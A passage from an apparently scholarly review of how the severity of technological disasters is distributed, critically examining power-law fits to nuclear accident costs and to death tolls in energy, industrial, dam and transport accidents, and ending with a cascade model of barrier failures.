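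Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, define these periods as the time in which the chance of at least one such event reaches one half, which makes them shorter than return periods in the usual sense. At a constant rate, the average interval between events is 1.44 times longer, or 87 to 216 years for an accident the size of Fukushima and 14 to 29 years for one the size of Three Mile Island.

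The Fukushima estimate is easy to reproduce. It uses 388 working reactors, each with 0.003 accidents a year above the $20 million threshold, for a total of 1.16 a year. Fukushima cost $166 billion, about 8,300 times the threshold. With an α of 0.55, 0.7% of accidents above the threshold reach that size, so the annual chance of one is 0.8% and the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 85 years. That time is 54 years with an α of 0.5 and 134 years with an α of 0.6. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.07 for an exponent estimated from 59 events, and varying α by two standard errors either way widens the range to between 24 and 300 years. This range excludes uncertainty about the shape of the curve and the cost data.

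The preprint gives shorter periods, with a 50% chance of an accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, Chernobyl within 27, and Three Mile Island within 10. For these figures, the authors used the top of their range for the rate (0.002 to 0.003) and, because they believe that the largest accidents are dragon-kings, a heavier tail with an α of 0.4 above $1.1 billion. With the lowest rate and a single power law, their results imply about 130 years for Fukushima instead of 50.

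Equation 10 of the preprint, which produces these periods, contains a slip. The left side is the probability of at least one event of a given size in τ years. The right side is

exp(−λvτ P(X ≥ x)),

where λ is the rate per reactor and v the number of reactors. This is the probability of no event, and the correct expression is one minus it. The slip leaves the 50% figures unharmed, because when the chance of no event is one half, so is the chance of at least one. At other probabilities it would matter a great deal. With an annual chance of 0.8%, the printed equation would give a 92% chance of another Fukushima within ten years instead of 8%.

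In the revised data, Chernobyl cost $259 billion, so the record since 1980 now contains two accidents at least as costly as Fukushima. If 0.7% of costly accidents reach that size, the chance of two or more among 59 is only about 6%. This could be bad luck, or the very largest accidents could be more common than the curve implies.

### What the dollar figures contain

Estimates of the cost of a single accident can differ by a factor of ten or more between the compilations. All figures in this table are in billions of dollars.

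| Event | Sovacool's list | Preprint | Revised data | Full cost, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 6.7 | 32 | 259 | 213–356 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | not covered | 166 | 166 | 244–415 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 11 | 110–225 |
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | 0.24 | below 1.3 | below 1.0 | 32–54 |
| Kashiwazaki earthquake, 2007 | 0.002 | below 1.3 | below 1.0 | 12.6–16.1 |

Entries marked "below" are events missing from the published lists of the fifteen costliest. Price levels differ between the columns, but inflation from 2006 to 2013 adds only 16%.

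Valuing each death at $6 million explains the first jump in Chernobyl's estimated cost. Sovacool's list attributes 4,056 deaths to the accident, worth $24.3 billion at that rate. Adding his $6.7 billion, adjusted for inflation, gives the preprint's $32 billion almost exactly. The value of the lives lost makes up three quarters of that figure. The preprint uses $6 million as a lower bound on the values that US agencies use, and doubling it would raise Chernobyl's total to $56 billion. The same deaths would account for only about a tenth of the revised figure of $259 billion.

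The claim that Fukushima alone accounts for close to 60% of all recorded damage is true only of the preprint, because the Chernobyl figure was later revised. According to Wheatley and colleagues, Chernobyl and Fukushima together account for 84% of the damage in the revised data, which leaves Fukushima with about a third. Some critics think that even the new Chernobyl figure is too low. The Russian political party Yabloko published a response to the preprint that puts the cost at $500 billion or more, based on official estimates from Ukraine, Belarus and Russia.

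Much of an accident's cost depends on what governments decide afterwards. In the 2018 estimate for Fukushima, replacing lost electricity and refitting other plants make up about two thirds of the cost. Japan shut down all its reactors after the accident and imported natural gas to replace them. If it had kept the undamaged plants running, the same meltdowns would have cost much less. The cost of evacuation and clean-up also depends on how much radiation the authorities accept. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that harm to life and health makes up less than 10% of Fukushima's cost and probably less than 25% of Chernobyl's.

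Counting refits and downtime also turns minor accidents into some of the costliest ones. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, a worker using a candle to find air leaks set fire to a seal, and the fire damaged safety-system cables but did not cause a meltdown. Changes that the fire prompted across the industry account for $30 billion to $50 billion of the 2018 estimate. The Kashiwazaki plant in Japan shut down safely in a 2007 earthquake that exceeded its design limits, and most of its cost comes from the long shutdown that followed. Sovacool had recorded only a leak of radioactive water there, at $2 million, so the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 6,000.

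The third costliest event in both versions of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* is an accident at Tsuruga, Japan, in December 1995, listed at $15.5 billion. The date and place match a leak at Monju, a prototype fast breeder reactor, in which sodium coolant escaped through a broken temperature sensor and caught fire. *Sodium Leak at Monju (I)*, by Mikami, Shono and Hiroi, who worked for the operator, reports no harm to staff or the surroundings. *Fire caused due to leakage of molten sodium*, by Itagaki and Tamura, describes damage to cables, ducts and floor plates and puts the financial cost at 10 million yen, roughly $100,000.

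The preprint gives no breakdown of the $15.5 billion. The fire damage is a negligible part of it, and scrapping the reactor would account for only a sixth, at about $2.6 billion by the operator's estimate, as reported by the South China Morning Post. Most of the rest is presumably construction spending or the value of the years in which the reactor did not run, so the figure is better understood as the cost of a failed project than of a sodium fire. Monju had been in operation for only four months, and the operators made matters worse by trying to conceal the extent of the damage.

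The 2018 compilation contains no event comparable to the preprint's Tsuruga entry. Apart from six named events, none of which is Monju, no power plant event in it cost more than $5 billion, and the 83 events at other civilian facilities cost $4 billion to $8 billion in total. Removing Tsuruga from the preprint's data would raise α only from 0.55 to about 0.58 and lower the estimated frequency of a Fukushima-sized loss by about a fifth. The removal matters more for the claim that the costliest accidents are dragon-kings, since Tsuruga is one of only three identified from the cost data.

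Missing events could have a larger effect. A search in English is more likely to miss a $40 million loss in the Soviet Union or China than a disaster the size of Chernobyl. In Hofert and Wüthrich's data, every reported Asian accident happened in India or Japan. The preprint's rates since 1980 are 0.0074 costly events per reactor-year in North America, 0.0025 in Western Europe and 0.0035 in Asia. North American reactors may have had more accidents, or the other regions may have reported fewer. If forty accidents of about $40 million each were missing from the record since 1980, the true α would be 0.73 instead of 0.55. Even with the missing accidents added to the accident rate, a loss of Fukushima's size would then be about a third as frequent as the published curve implies.

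### INES and NAMS

The official measure of severity is the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA introduced in 1990. It runs from 0 to 7, and events at level 4 or above count as accidents. Each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated 7, and Three Mile Island is rated 5.

INES is hard to use in statistics because it combines different kinds of harm. A single death or a small release of radiation outside the plant can put an event at level 4, but a near miss that harms nobody cannot be rated above 3, however close it came to disaster. The 2011 tsunami also flooded Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometres from the plant that melted down. One external power line survived there, and the operators kept all four reactors under control. Wheatley and colleagues point out that if each level is ten times worse than the one below,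 an event with a 10% chance of becoming a level 7 accident has the same expected harm as a level 6 accident.

Also, only 72 of the preprint's 174 events have a score, including 74% of those in Western Europe but only 20% of those in North America. Every accident beyond a certain size gets a 7, which is a further problem for studying the tail.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* argues that Fukushima would need an INES score between 10 and 11 to match its cost. The paper drew a line through the logarithm of cost at each INES level and extended it to Fukushima. Cost rises by a factor of only 2.7 per level on that line, so a very costly accident scores far above 7. The result also depends on the cost estimate. On the preprint's line, Chernobyl would score 9 at $32 billion and 11 at $259 billion. INES does not measure cost, so the mismatch is more a sign that cost is only loosely related to radiation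 than that the scores are wrong.

David Smythe proposed the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale (NAMS) in 2011 as a continuous alternative with no upper limit. The magnitude is

M = log₁₀(20R),

where R is the radiation released, in terabecquerels. One more unit means ten times as much radiation. Chernobyl scores 8.0, which corresponds to 5 million terabecquerels, and Fukushima 7.5. By comparison with NAMS, INES squeezes large releases together, since one step in INES corresponds to an average of 1.7 units, or about 50 times as much radiation.

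The scale also has data problems. Three Mile Island scores 7.9, which implies that it released almost as much radiation as Chernobyl. But Sornette and colleagues leave it out of their count of large releases because they judge that little radioactive gas and iodine escaped. The preprint has NAMS scores for only 33 events, and the four highest, including Three Mile Island, are its main evidence for a separate class of runaway accidents.

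The preprint fitted a curve to the 15 events above magnitude 3.5, treating the top four only as larger than the rest rather than using their exact magnitudes. It got an exponent of 0.72, which it treats as close to the 0.61 from a similar fit to costs. However, the two exponents are in different units, because NAMS uses base-10 logarithms and the cost fit uses natural logarithms. Converted to the α used for costs, the exponent for radiation released is 0.31 ± 0.13. If that is right, the tail for radiation is even heavier than the tail for costs, although with 15 events the difference could be due to chance.

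### Comparison with safety assessments

The nuclear industry estimates accident risk with probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and trace what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. They then use the failure rates of components and operators to estimate the probability of each sequence of events. The PSA for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 200 starting events and millions of sequences.

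For most existing reactors, probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) puts the chance of core damage between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, and the chance of a large early release of radiation at about a tenth of that. Sornette and colleagues compared these figures with the historical record, which had three core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or five if the three melted reactors at Fukushima count separately. At the higher PSA rate, the expected number is 1 to 1.5, and the chance of three or more is 8% to 19%, which makes the record unlikely but not extraordinary. At the lower rate, the expected number is at most 0.15, and the chance of three or more is 1 in 2,000 or less.

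The gap is wider for costs. Sornette and colleagues compared their loss curve with the one American engineers derived by PSA in the 1970s, and found that PSA had underestimated the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Hofert and Wüthrich estimate that an average reactor has a 3 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident costing more than $10 billion. A 1998 assessment of the Mühleberg plant in Switzerland had put the chance at 1 in 10 million, 300 times lower, though one well-run plant may be much safer than the average.

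PSA specialists reply that the method is sound but that users often apply it to a limited set of dangers. Many assessments cover only normal operation, or only failures that start inside the plant, and they treat each reactor as if it stood alone in an undisturbed environment. Such a study leaves out an earthquake and tsunami that disable several reactors at once. The reply is fair for Fukushima but weaker for Three Mile Island, where equipment failures and operator errors damaged the core of a single reactor. It also implies that a limited PSA does not estimate a plant's total risk, although insurers and politicians sometimes use it that way.

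Some nuclear experts object to using the historical statistics because every reactor is different and the industry changes its designs and procedures after each accident, so past frequencies may not apply to today's plants. After the Windscale fire, for example, designers adopted the principle of several independent barriers against a release. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette answer in the preprint that people and firms also differ and learn from accidents, yet insurers still find stable patterns in their losses. But stable patterns in other kinds of insurance don't show that reactor accidents have one. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette also found that accident rates fell after Chernobyl, which supports part of the objection.

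### Precursors and external causes

Near misses can be used to test whether reactors have become safer. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) studied precursors, events that would have damaged a reactor core if something else had also gone wrong. Each precursor is assigned a probability that it would have led to core damage. Adding these probabilities and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives an estimated rate of core damage. The method can track changes over time because it uses hundreds of events instead of five.

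The five actual core damage accidents in 15,000 reactor-years give an average rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 95% interval from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. The precursors suggest that this average is out of date, at least for the United States. The American rate was around 2 × 10⁻³ in the 1970s, according to the country's nuclear regulator, and the precursor estimate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. The precursor estimate now supports PSA values below 10⁻⁴ and perhaps as low as 10⁻⁵. Much of the gap between PSA values and the historical rate may therefore come from comparing PSAs of modern plants with accidents at older ones.

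This only partly vindicates PSA, because the probabilities attached to the American precursors come from PSA models. Those models missed 30% of the significant precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010. The estimates for other regions are cruder because they are converted from INES scores. They are near 10⁻⁴ for Western Europe since Three Mile Island and about 5 × 10⁻⁴ for Eastern Europe over its whole history, even excluding Chernobyl.

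The same paper reaches a much milder conclusion about nuclear power than the preprint *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. It multiplies a rate of 10⁻⁴ core damage accidents per reactor-year by an average cost of $100 billion per accident. The result is $10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, which is several times less than the external costs of fossil fuels. One author works at the Leibstadt plant. The calculation assumes a finite average cost, but the preprint's power law has a finite average only with a cut-off. With the cut-off at Fukushima's cost, the preprint gives an expected loss of about $1.5 billion a year for all the world's reactors. The milder paper's figure comes to $3.9 billion a year for 388 reactors, so the two papers differ more in tone than in their numbers.

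Researchers can also use the larger ETH Zurich database to study causes. According to *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database*, 52% of its events began outside the nuclear island, the part of a plant that contains the reactor and its main safety systems. The emergency power and emergency cooling systems were affected most often, and human and organisational factors contributed about as much as technical ones.

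Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, applied simplified PSA models to the precursors in this database. They found that precursor severities follow a Pareto distribution, apart from a runaway group at the top, and that external factors account for 95% of the risk. A PSA that covered only internal failures would therefore omit nearly all of the risk. The 95% is consistent with the 52% because it weights events by how close they came to disaster, whereas the 52% only counts them. They calculate that new designs that deal with external factors could reduce accidents of Fukushima's scale to about one in 300 years of worldwide operation. That is a target for future reactors; the 2017 article implies an average interval of 87 to 216 years for existing ones.

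*Search for Scaling Laws in Nuclear and Radiological Events* (Pazsit and Avdic, 2026) uses the ETH Zurich data and a database of radiological incidents. In both, the times between successive events follow an exponential distribution, as they would if events occurred independently at a constant rate. This supports the first half of the forecasting formula, although the fall in costly accidents after Chernobyl shows that the rate has not always been constant. On severity, Pazsit and Avdic conclude only that the data "may follow a power law". Sornette and colleagues had fitted a power law to accident costs more than a decade earlier, and with more confidence, though Pazsit and Avdic believe theirs is the first study of such laws for nuclear events.

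## Deaths in industrial, dam and transport disasters

Researchers measure the severity of nuclear accidents mostly in dollars, but accidents involving mines, dams, chemical plants, trains, aircraft and ships have killed enough people that their severity can be measured in deaths. Deaths are easier to count than costs, which require estimating the value of losses such as a year of electricity. But the records differ widely in what they include, and the fitted exponents range from about 0.4 to nearly 3.

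### ENSAD and F-N curves

Much of the evidence on energy accidents comes from the Energy-related Severe Accident Database (ENSAD), which the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, began work on in the 1990s. It covers accidents since 1970 at every stage of an energy chain, from exploration and mining to transport, power generation and waste. Burgherr, Eckle and Hirschberg (2011) write in *Final Report on Severe Accident Risks including Key Indicators* that power plants play only a minor part in fossil-fuel accidents, so a database limited to them would badly underestimate the risk.

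ENSAD classes an accident as severe if it meets any of seven criteria: five deaths, ten injuries, 200 evacuees, $5 million of damage in 2000 prices, a release of 10,000 tonnes of hydrocarbons, a forced clean-up of 25 square kilometres, or an extensive ban on eating local food. Studies of severity mostly use only accidents with five or more deaths, because reports of injuries and losses are less consistent. Other disaster databases have higher death thresholds, ten for EM-DAT and 20 for the reinsurer Swiss Re's database.

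Safety specialists usually present such records as an F-N curve, a plot on logarithmic axes of how many accidents a year (F) kill at least N people. F is the accident rate multiplied by the survival function. For example, the F-N curve for the twelve hydropower accidents outside the OECD between 1970 and 2008 starts at 0.31 accidents a year with at least five deaths and ends at 0.026 a year with at least 26,000.

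If severities follow a power law, the F-N curve is a straight line with a downward slope of α. A fall in the accident rate lowers the whole line without changing its slope. Some papers plot the share of accidents instead of the yearly number, which doesn't affect the slope either.

### Coal, oil and gas

*Comparative Risk Assessment for Fossil Energy Chains Using Bayesian Model Averaging* compared six curves using ENSAD accidents from 1970 to 2016, favouring the inverse Gaussian and the lognormal. The groups it compared contain very different numbers of accidents. The coal industry in OECD countries had 110 severe accidents in 47 years, while China's had 1,182 in the nine years from 2000 to 2008. The Chinese accidents killed an average of 12 people, compared with 27 in the OECD.

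The study first weighted all six curves equally, then reweighted them by how closely they fit the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. For the 494 oil accidents outside the OECD, which killed 17,832 people, the inverse Gaussian's final weight was about 150 times the lognormal's and more than 250,000 times the generalised Pareto's.

Spada and Burgherr argue that the inverse Gaussian suits records with extreme events better than the lognormal does, because its failure rate levels off at a constant while the lognormal's falls towards zero. The failure rate here is the chance that a death toll that has reached a certain size goes no higher. A constant failure rate produces an exponential tail and a falling one produces a heavier tail, so this property instead makes the lognormal the better candidate for extreme events.

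The scores are also odd. The best curve for the 1,182 Chinese coal accidents scored 381. If the fit treated each accident separately, that score would mean that the curve typically gave the actual death toll a probability of about 86%, which is impossible for a curve that has to cover tolls from five to more than 200. The scores probably come from grouped data, such as the number of accidents at each toll, in which case the large accidents would not have their normal weight.

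The fitted averages also differ from the raw averages. In the model, the average toll of a Chinese coal accident rose slightly between 1994–1999 and 2000–2008 and then roughly halved. The raw average fell throughout, from 13.5 to 12.4 to 8.9 deaths per accident. The ranking of the curves is therefore weak evidence about the far tail.

Nine years earlier, Burgherr and his colleagues at the same institute had fitted a generalised Pareto distribution only to accidents above a threshold, and kept the observed frequencies below it. They raised the threshold until the fitted tail stopped changing. They based accident rates on the years 2000 to 2008, because rates had been falling in OECD countries and rising elsewhere. They used all the accidents since 1970 for severity, because there were too few large ones to detect a trend.

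Burgherr and colleagues justify the Pareto tail by arguing that extreme value theory makes extreme events follow a power law, although the theory also allows thinner tails. They used the fitted tail cautiously. One of their indicators is the death toll that an energy chain exceeds with a probability of 5 in 100,000 per gigawatt-year of electricity, which is about a year's output from a large power station. They chose that probability so that the death toll would be close to that of the deadliest accident on record, and they drew their F-N curves as dashed lines beyond that point.

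The two results are compatible because the first depends mostly on small accidents and the second only on the largest. Fitting the tail separately is better for estimating very large accidents, but it uses far fewer accidents.

The record also changes between editions. ENSAD listed 351 severe oil accidents outside the OECD up to 2008, with 19,376 deaths. A later edition covering eight more years listed 494 accidents but about 1,500 fewer deaths. The institute must have lowered some earlier death tolls or removed some accidents.

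A fitted curve does not explain why some accidents grow so large. In *Dynamics of severe accidents in the oil & gas energy sector*, Mignan, Spada and colleagues (2022) used more than a thousand ENSAD accidents at refineries, on tankers and in gas networks to build a graph of how accidents develop. Such a graph can show how a leak leads to a fire and then an explosion, which a list of death tolls leaves out.

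### Mines, factories and chemicals

Most fatal industrial accidents kill one person. *Relative Risk of High-Danger Industries in China from 2004 to 2016* counts 66,105 fatal accidents in five dangerous industries and 90,886 deaths, an average of 1.4 per accident. The same record includes the 2015 explosion in Tianjin, which left 173 people dead or missing.

*Size–Frequency Distribution Characteristic of Fatalities Due to Workplace Accidents and Industry Dependency* (2025) fits power laws to about a decade of Chinese accidents and finds a different exponent for almost every industry. The exponent α is 1.55 for coal mining, 2.16 for hazardous chemicals, 2.15 for transport and 2.92 for construction. An accident ten times deadlier is therefore 35 times rarer in coal mining and about 830 times rarer in construction. The paper attributes this difference to gas explosions, which can kill many miners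 at once, whereas most construction accidents are falls or blows from falling objects that kill a single worker.

The ranking of the industries is more believable than the exponents. The paper rules out the exponential, stretched exponential and lognormal curves by checking whether the points look straight on logarithmic axes, but a lognormal also looks straight over a short range. It then fits the line with a regression meant for independent counts, but the points on a cumulative plot are not independent, because each one includes all the deadlier accidents. The exponent for coal mining also varied between 1.3 and 1.9 from year to year.

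Like Mauro and colleagues, the paper concludes that preventing small accidents will help to control large ones. But its own explanation of the exponents gives reason to doubt this, because measures that stop workers falling off scaffolding do not protect miners from gas.

The published slopes for accidents in chemical transport are mostly lower, which means heavier tails. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *A Normal Distribution-Based Methodology for Analysis of Fatal Accidents*, reanalysed an earlier survey of 1,932 road and rail accidents involving hazardous materials in more than 95 countries between 1931 and 2004. Only 242 were fatal. The F-N slope was about 0.8 for road and 0.75 for rail.

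These slopes combine regions with very different values. The slope was 1.11 for a group of rich countries that includes the United States, Canada and Japan, and 1.08 for the European Union, but only 0.43 for the rest of the world. Accidents with at least 100 deaths were about 13 times rarer than those with at least 10 in the first group, but less than three times rarer in the rest of the world.

Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to economic development and attention to safety, but missing data may explain much of the difference. An international survey is likely to include a tanker crash that kills two people in Ohio but not one in rural India, and leaving out small accidents makes a tail look heavier. Chinese data support this explanation. China belongs to the third group, but road accident data from Chinese sources have a slope of 1.24 for 2000–2008 and 1.69 for 2013–2017, so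 the tail is thinner than that of the rich countries.

The rise in China's slope from 1.24 to 1.69 is weaker evidence of progress than Ren and colleagues suggest. They calculate the slope by drawing a line from the top of the F-N curve, which counts every fatal accident, to each point further down, and averaging the slopes of these lines. For 2013–2017, the average line runs below the two deadliest accidents, which killed 40 and 58 people. With a slope of 1.69, the expected number of accidents with 40 or more deaths among the 217 fatal accidents in that record is 0.4, and the chance of two or more is about 7%. Ren and colleagues prefer the average line to an ordinary fit because the two deadliest accidents influence it less, but those accidents matter most for the tail.

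The deadliest chemical accident happened at a fixed plant, a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, that leaked methyl isocyanate gas over the city at night in December 1984. The state government counted 3,787 deaths, and other estimates run to 15,000 or more. The toll was so high partly because crowded settlements stood next to the factory. With the Chinese exponent of 2.16 for hazardous chemicals, an accident that kills 3,800 people should be about 12 million times rarer than one that kills two. With the slope of 0.43 for transport accidents outside the rich countries, it should be only about 25 times rarer. Neither figure is a sound estimate for chemical plants, and the published slopes differ too much to establish how rare such an accident should be.

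### Dams

Hydropower accidents are rare but can be extremely deadly. For 1970 to 2008, ENSAD lists one severe hydropower accident in the OECD, the 1976 failure of the Teton dam in the United States, which killed 14 people, and one in the European Union, at Belci in Romania in 1991, which killed 116. The Banqiao and Shimantan dam failures of 1975 account for 26,000 of the 30,007 deaths ENSAD lists outside the OECD. That entry covers more than one accident, because the rains of Typhoon Nina broke about 60 other dams in the same few days.

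The official toll of 26,000 for Banqiao counts people who died in the flood. Widely cited estimates add about 145,000 deaths from the famine and epidemics that followed, for a total of 171,000, and the highest estimates reach 230,000. The official toll is the more consistent choice for fitting a curve because ENSAD's comparisons use immediate deaths. Those comparisons leave out nearly all the deaths that researchers attribute to Chernobyl's radiation, so adding later deaths for Banqiao alone would mix two measures of harm in one record.

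The choice of toll has little effect on α. The totals limit the maximum-likelihood estimate even if we don't know every accident's toll. If twelve accidents killed at least five people each and 30,007 altogether, and the largest killed 26,000, the estimate of α must be between 0.22 and 0.79. It is 0.22 if the other eleven each killed the same number, and 0.79 if ten of them killed five people each and the eleventh killed the rest.

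| Toll used for 1975 | Possible range of α | Average deaths per accident |
|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 0.22 to 0.79 | 2,500 |
| 171,000 | 0.21 to 0.70 | 14,600 |
| 230,000 | 0.21 to 0.69 | 19,500 |
| Event left out | 0.23 to 1.65 | 364 |

Leaving the event out altogether matters more, because α could then be above 1, which would make the average finite even without a cut-off. But a dozen accidents are far too few for a reliable fit, and these involve different kinds of dam in different countries, so the limits on α show only which values a fit to this record could produce.

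The cut-off for a dam failure depends on how many people are in the path of the water when it arrives. Burgherr and colleagues cite a model of the total failure of a large Swiss dam in which 7,125 to 11,050 people die if nobody is warned, and 2 to 27 die if people have two hours to leave. Warnings were hard to give at Banqiao because the dam broke in the middle of the night, after the storm had cut communications.

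### Trains

Andrew Evans, a statistician at Imperial College London, compiled much of the evidence on British transport accidents. His F-N curves for the Health and Safety Executive's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* compare rail, road and air accidents between 1967 and 2001. They also separate out the train accidents preventable by automatic train protection, which brakes a train before it can pass a red signal.

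Large accidents can happen soon after the period a study covers. In *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways*, Evans (2000) analysed the years 1967 to 1997. Before the paper came out, a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed about 30 people. It was by far the most severe British accident with modern rolling stock.

*Fatal train accidents on Europe's railways* (Evans, 2011) covers a larger sample of collisions and derailments in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland from 1980 to 2009. Between 1990 and 2009, the number of fatal accidents per train-kilometre fell by 6.3% a year, while the average toll was 4.1 deaths per accident, with no clear trend. The F-N curve moved down without becoming steeper, much as the curve for costly nuclear accidents did after Chernobyl.

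Evans describes the distribution of deaths as very skewed, with many small accidents. The worst, at Eschede in Germany in 1998, killed 101 people. If the tolls followed a power law from one death upwards, an average of 4.1 deaths would correspond to an α of about 1.3, and about 1 in 370 fatal accidents would kill 100 people or more. These estimates are rough, because an average is a poor basis for estimating an exponent and the tolls may not follow a power law.

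Evans estimated how many small accidents were missing by extending the later trend backwards. This gave 259 fatal collisions and derailments in the 1980s, but his press reports and other sources contained only 149. The ratio of small to large accidents also suggested that about 100 were missing. He considered the record complete for accidents with four or more deaths, so a fit to the whole period should start at four deaths.

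Evans (2020) reports in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* that 2019 was the twelfth year in a row without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun, and that the estimated rate of such accidents had fallen to 0.17 a year. Those twelve years help to estimate how often fatal accidents happen, but they provide no new death tolls for estimating the tail of the severity distribution. The run ended in August 2020, when a derailment near Stonehaven in Scotland killed three people.

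### Aircraft and ships

The distribution of deaths in air accidents has a clear cut-off. Tseng, Lee and Li (2009), in *Heavy-tailed distributions in fatal traffic accidents*, examined plane crashes from 1978 to 2007, excluding terrorism. Between 5 and 200 deaths, the tolls roughly followed a power law with an α between 0.4 and 0.6. Above 200, the frequency dropped quickly because few aircraft carry more people than that.

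The cut-off greatly reduces the predicted number of accidents with very high death tolls. An accident happened about every five days, or some 2,100 times over the thirty years. If half of them killed five or more people, a power law with an α of 0.5 and no cut-off would predict about 75 accidents with at least 1,000 deaths, but none occurred.

Tseng and colleagues also offer a simple explanation for the heavy tail. They assume that every aircraft is equally likely to crash and that a crash is equally likely to kill any number of people from one to the aircraft's full capacity. If all aircraft had 100 seats, the distribution would be flat up to 100 deaths and zero above that. In a mixed fleet, a crash of any aircraft can kill ten people, but only a crash of the largest can kill 300, so small tolls are more common than large ones.

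Their simulation used the capacities of real aircraft and produced an approximate power law with an α of about 0.2, or 0.3 if domestic flights outnumber international ones by three to one. That tail is somewhat heavier than the real one. The model has no chain reactions or critical state, so the spread of aircraft sizes alone produces the tail, much as the concentration of property can in Jo and Ko's model of storm damage.

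The cap on deaths can exceed the capacity of one aircraft, because aircraft can collide. In March 1977, the year before this record begins, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway on the Spanish island of Tenerife, killing 583 of the 644 people aboard. That was more than either aircraft was carrying. The cap has since risen as aircraft have grown larger. Regulators have certified the Airbus A380 for up to 853 passengers, so a collision between two full ones could kill about 1,700 people, plus anyone on the ground.

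Ships can carry far more people than their official capacity. In December 1987 the Philippine ferry Doña Paz collided with the oil tanker Vector, and both caught fire. The ferry was licensed for about 1,500 passengers but was carrying more than 4,000, fewer than half of whom were on the passenger list. About 4,400 people died and 26 survived. An analyst who used the licensed capacity as the cut-off for deaths would have set it too low by a factor of almost three.

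The collision also shows how the definition of a sector affects its tail. It was a ferry disaster, but under ENSAD's full-chain approach it was also an oil accident because of the tanker's cargo. It would account for about a quarter of all deaths in severe oil accidents outside the OECD.

Ren and colleagues report that the F-N curve for marine accidents with hazardous materials has a hump instead of being a straight line. A plausible reason is that a sinking or an explosion often kills most of a crew, which would produce many death tolls of similar size. A single exponent would describe such a curve badly.

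### Comparing the sectors

The fits below use different thresholds and methods, so small differences between their exponents mean little.

| Sector | Data | Curve | α | Largest event | Natural cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, oil and gas | ENSAD, 1970–2016 | Inverse Gaussian or lognormal overall; generalised Pareto also used for the tail | None for the overall fits | Doña Paz and Vector, 1987, about 4,400 deaths | People in the mine, on the ship or near the site |
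| Coal mining | China, about a decade | Power law, with rivals excluded by eye | 1.55 | Benxihu, China, 1942, 1,549 deaths | People underground |
| Chemical industry | China, about a decade | Power law, with rivals excluded by eye | 2.16 | Bhopal, India, 1984, at least 3,787 deaths | People downwind |
| Hazardous materials by road and rail | More than 95 countries, 1931–2004 | Straight F-N line | 0.43 to 1.11 by region | Nishapur, Iran, 2004, about 300 deaths | People near the route |
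| Hydropower dams | ENSAD outside the OECD, 1970–2008 | Too few accidents to choose | 0.22 to 0.79, from totals only | Banqiao and Shimantan, 1975, 26,000 deaths | People in the flood's path |
| Trains | Europe, 1980–2009 | Very skewed, no fitted curve | About 1.3 if a power law | Eschede, Germany, 1998, 101 deaths | People aboard and nearby |
| Aircraft | Worldwide, 1978–2007 | Power law from 5 to 200 deaths, then a sharp drop | 0.4 to 0.6 | Tenerife, 1977, 583 deaths | People aboard the aircraft and on the ground |
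| Ships | Accidents with hazardous materials | Humped F-N curve | None | Doña Paz, 1987, about 4,400 deaths | People actually aboard |

Heavy or strongly skewed tails are common in these sectors, but their exponents differ. At an α of 0.43, an accident a hundred times deadlier is about 7 times rarer, and at 2.16 it is about 21,000 times rarer. This spread is partly real, since a mine explosion and a fall from scaffolding put different numbers of people at risk, and partly due to small accidents missing from the records and weak fitting methods. Premise 1 therefore holds only in part. The records support the claim that death tolls are unequal, but any single α for technological disasters depends largely on the sector chosen to estimate it.

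## Cascades and dragon-kings: what produces the largest events

A fitted exponent describes how unequal accidents are in size, but not why a few grow so large. One explanation is that failures cascade, with each one adding to the damage and possibly setting off another. This process can produce a power law by itself. If the process changes once an accident becomes large, the largest events can exceed what a power law fitted to the smaller ones predicts.

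### How a cascade produces a power law

Sornette and colleagues modelled a nuclear accident as a series of safety barriers. An initial fault does damage S₀. Each barrier then fails with probability β, and the accident ends at the first one that holds. In the simplest version, each failure multiplies the damage by Λ.

An accident gets past at least n barriers with probability βⁿ, and by then the damage has reached S₀Λⁿ. Therefore

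P(X ≥ S₀Λⁿ) = βⁿ.

To write this in terms of the damage x instead of the number of barriers, set x = S₀Λⁿ, so that n = ln(x/S₀)/ln Λ. Then

P(X ≥ x) = β^(ln(x/S₀)/ln Λ) = (x/S₀)^(−α), where α = ln(1/β)/ln Λ.

This is a power law with threshold S₀. For example, if one barrier in five fails and each failure makes the damage ten times worse, then β = 0.2 and Λ = 10. One accident in five grows at least tenfold, one in 25 at least a hundredfold and one in 125 at least a thousandfold. The exponent α is ln 5/ln 10, or 0.70, which matches the exponent that Sornette and colleagues measured for the costs of nuclear accidents.

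In the published version of the model, total damage is the sum of the damage from every stage, and each stage does Λ times as much damage as the one before. Summing the stages bends the curve at small sizes but leaves α unchanged. If Λ is 1, each stage adds the same amount and the distribution is exponential. If Λ is below 1, each stage adds less than the last, and the total cannot exceed a fixed maximum. The tail is therefore heavy only if Λ is above 1, meaning each stage does more damage than the last.

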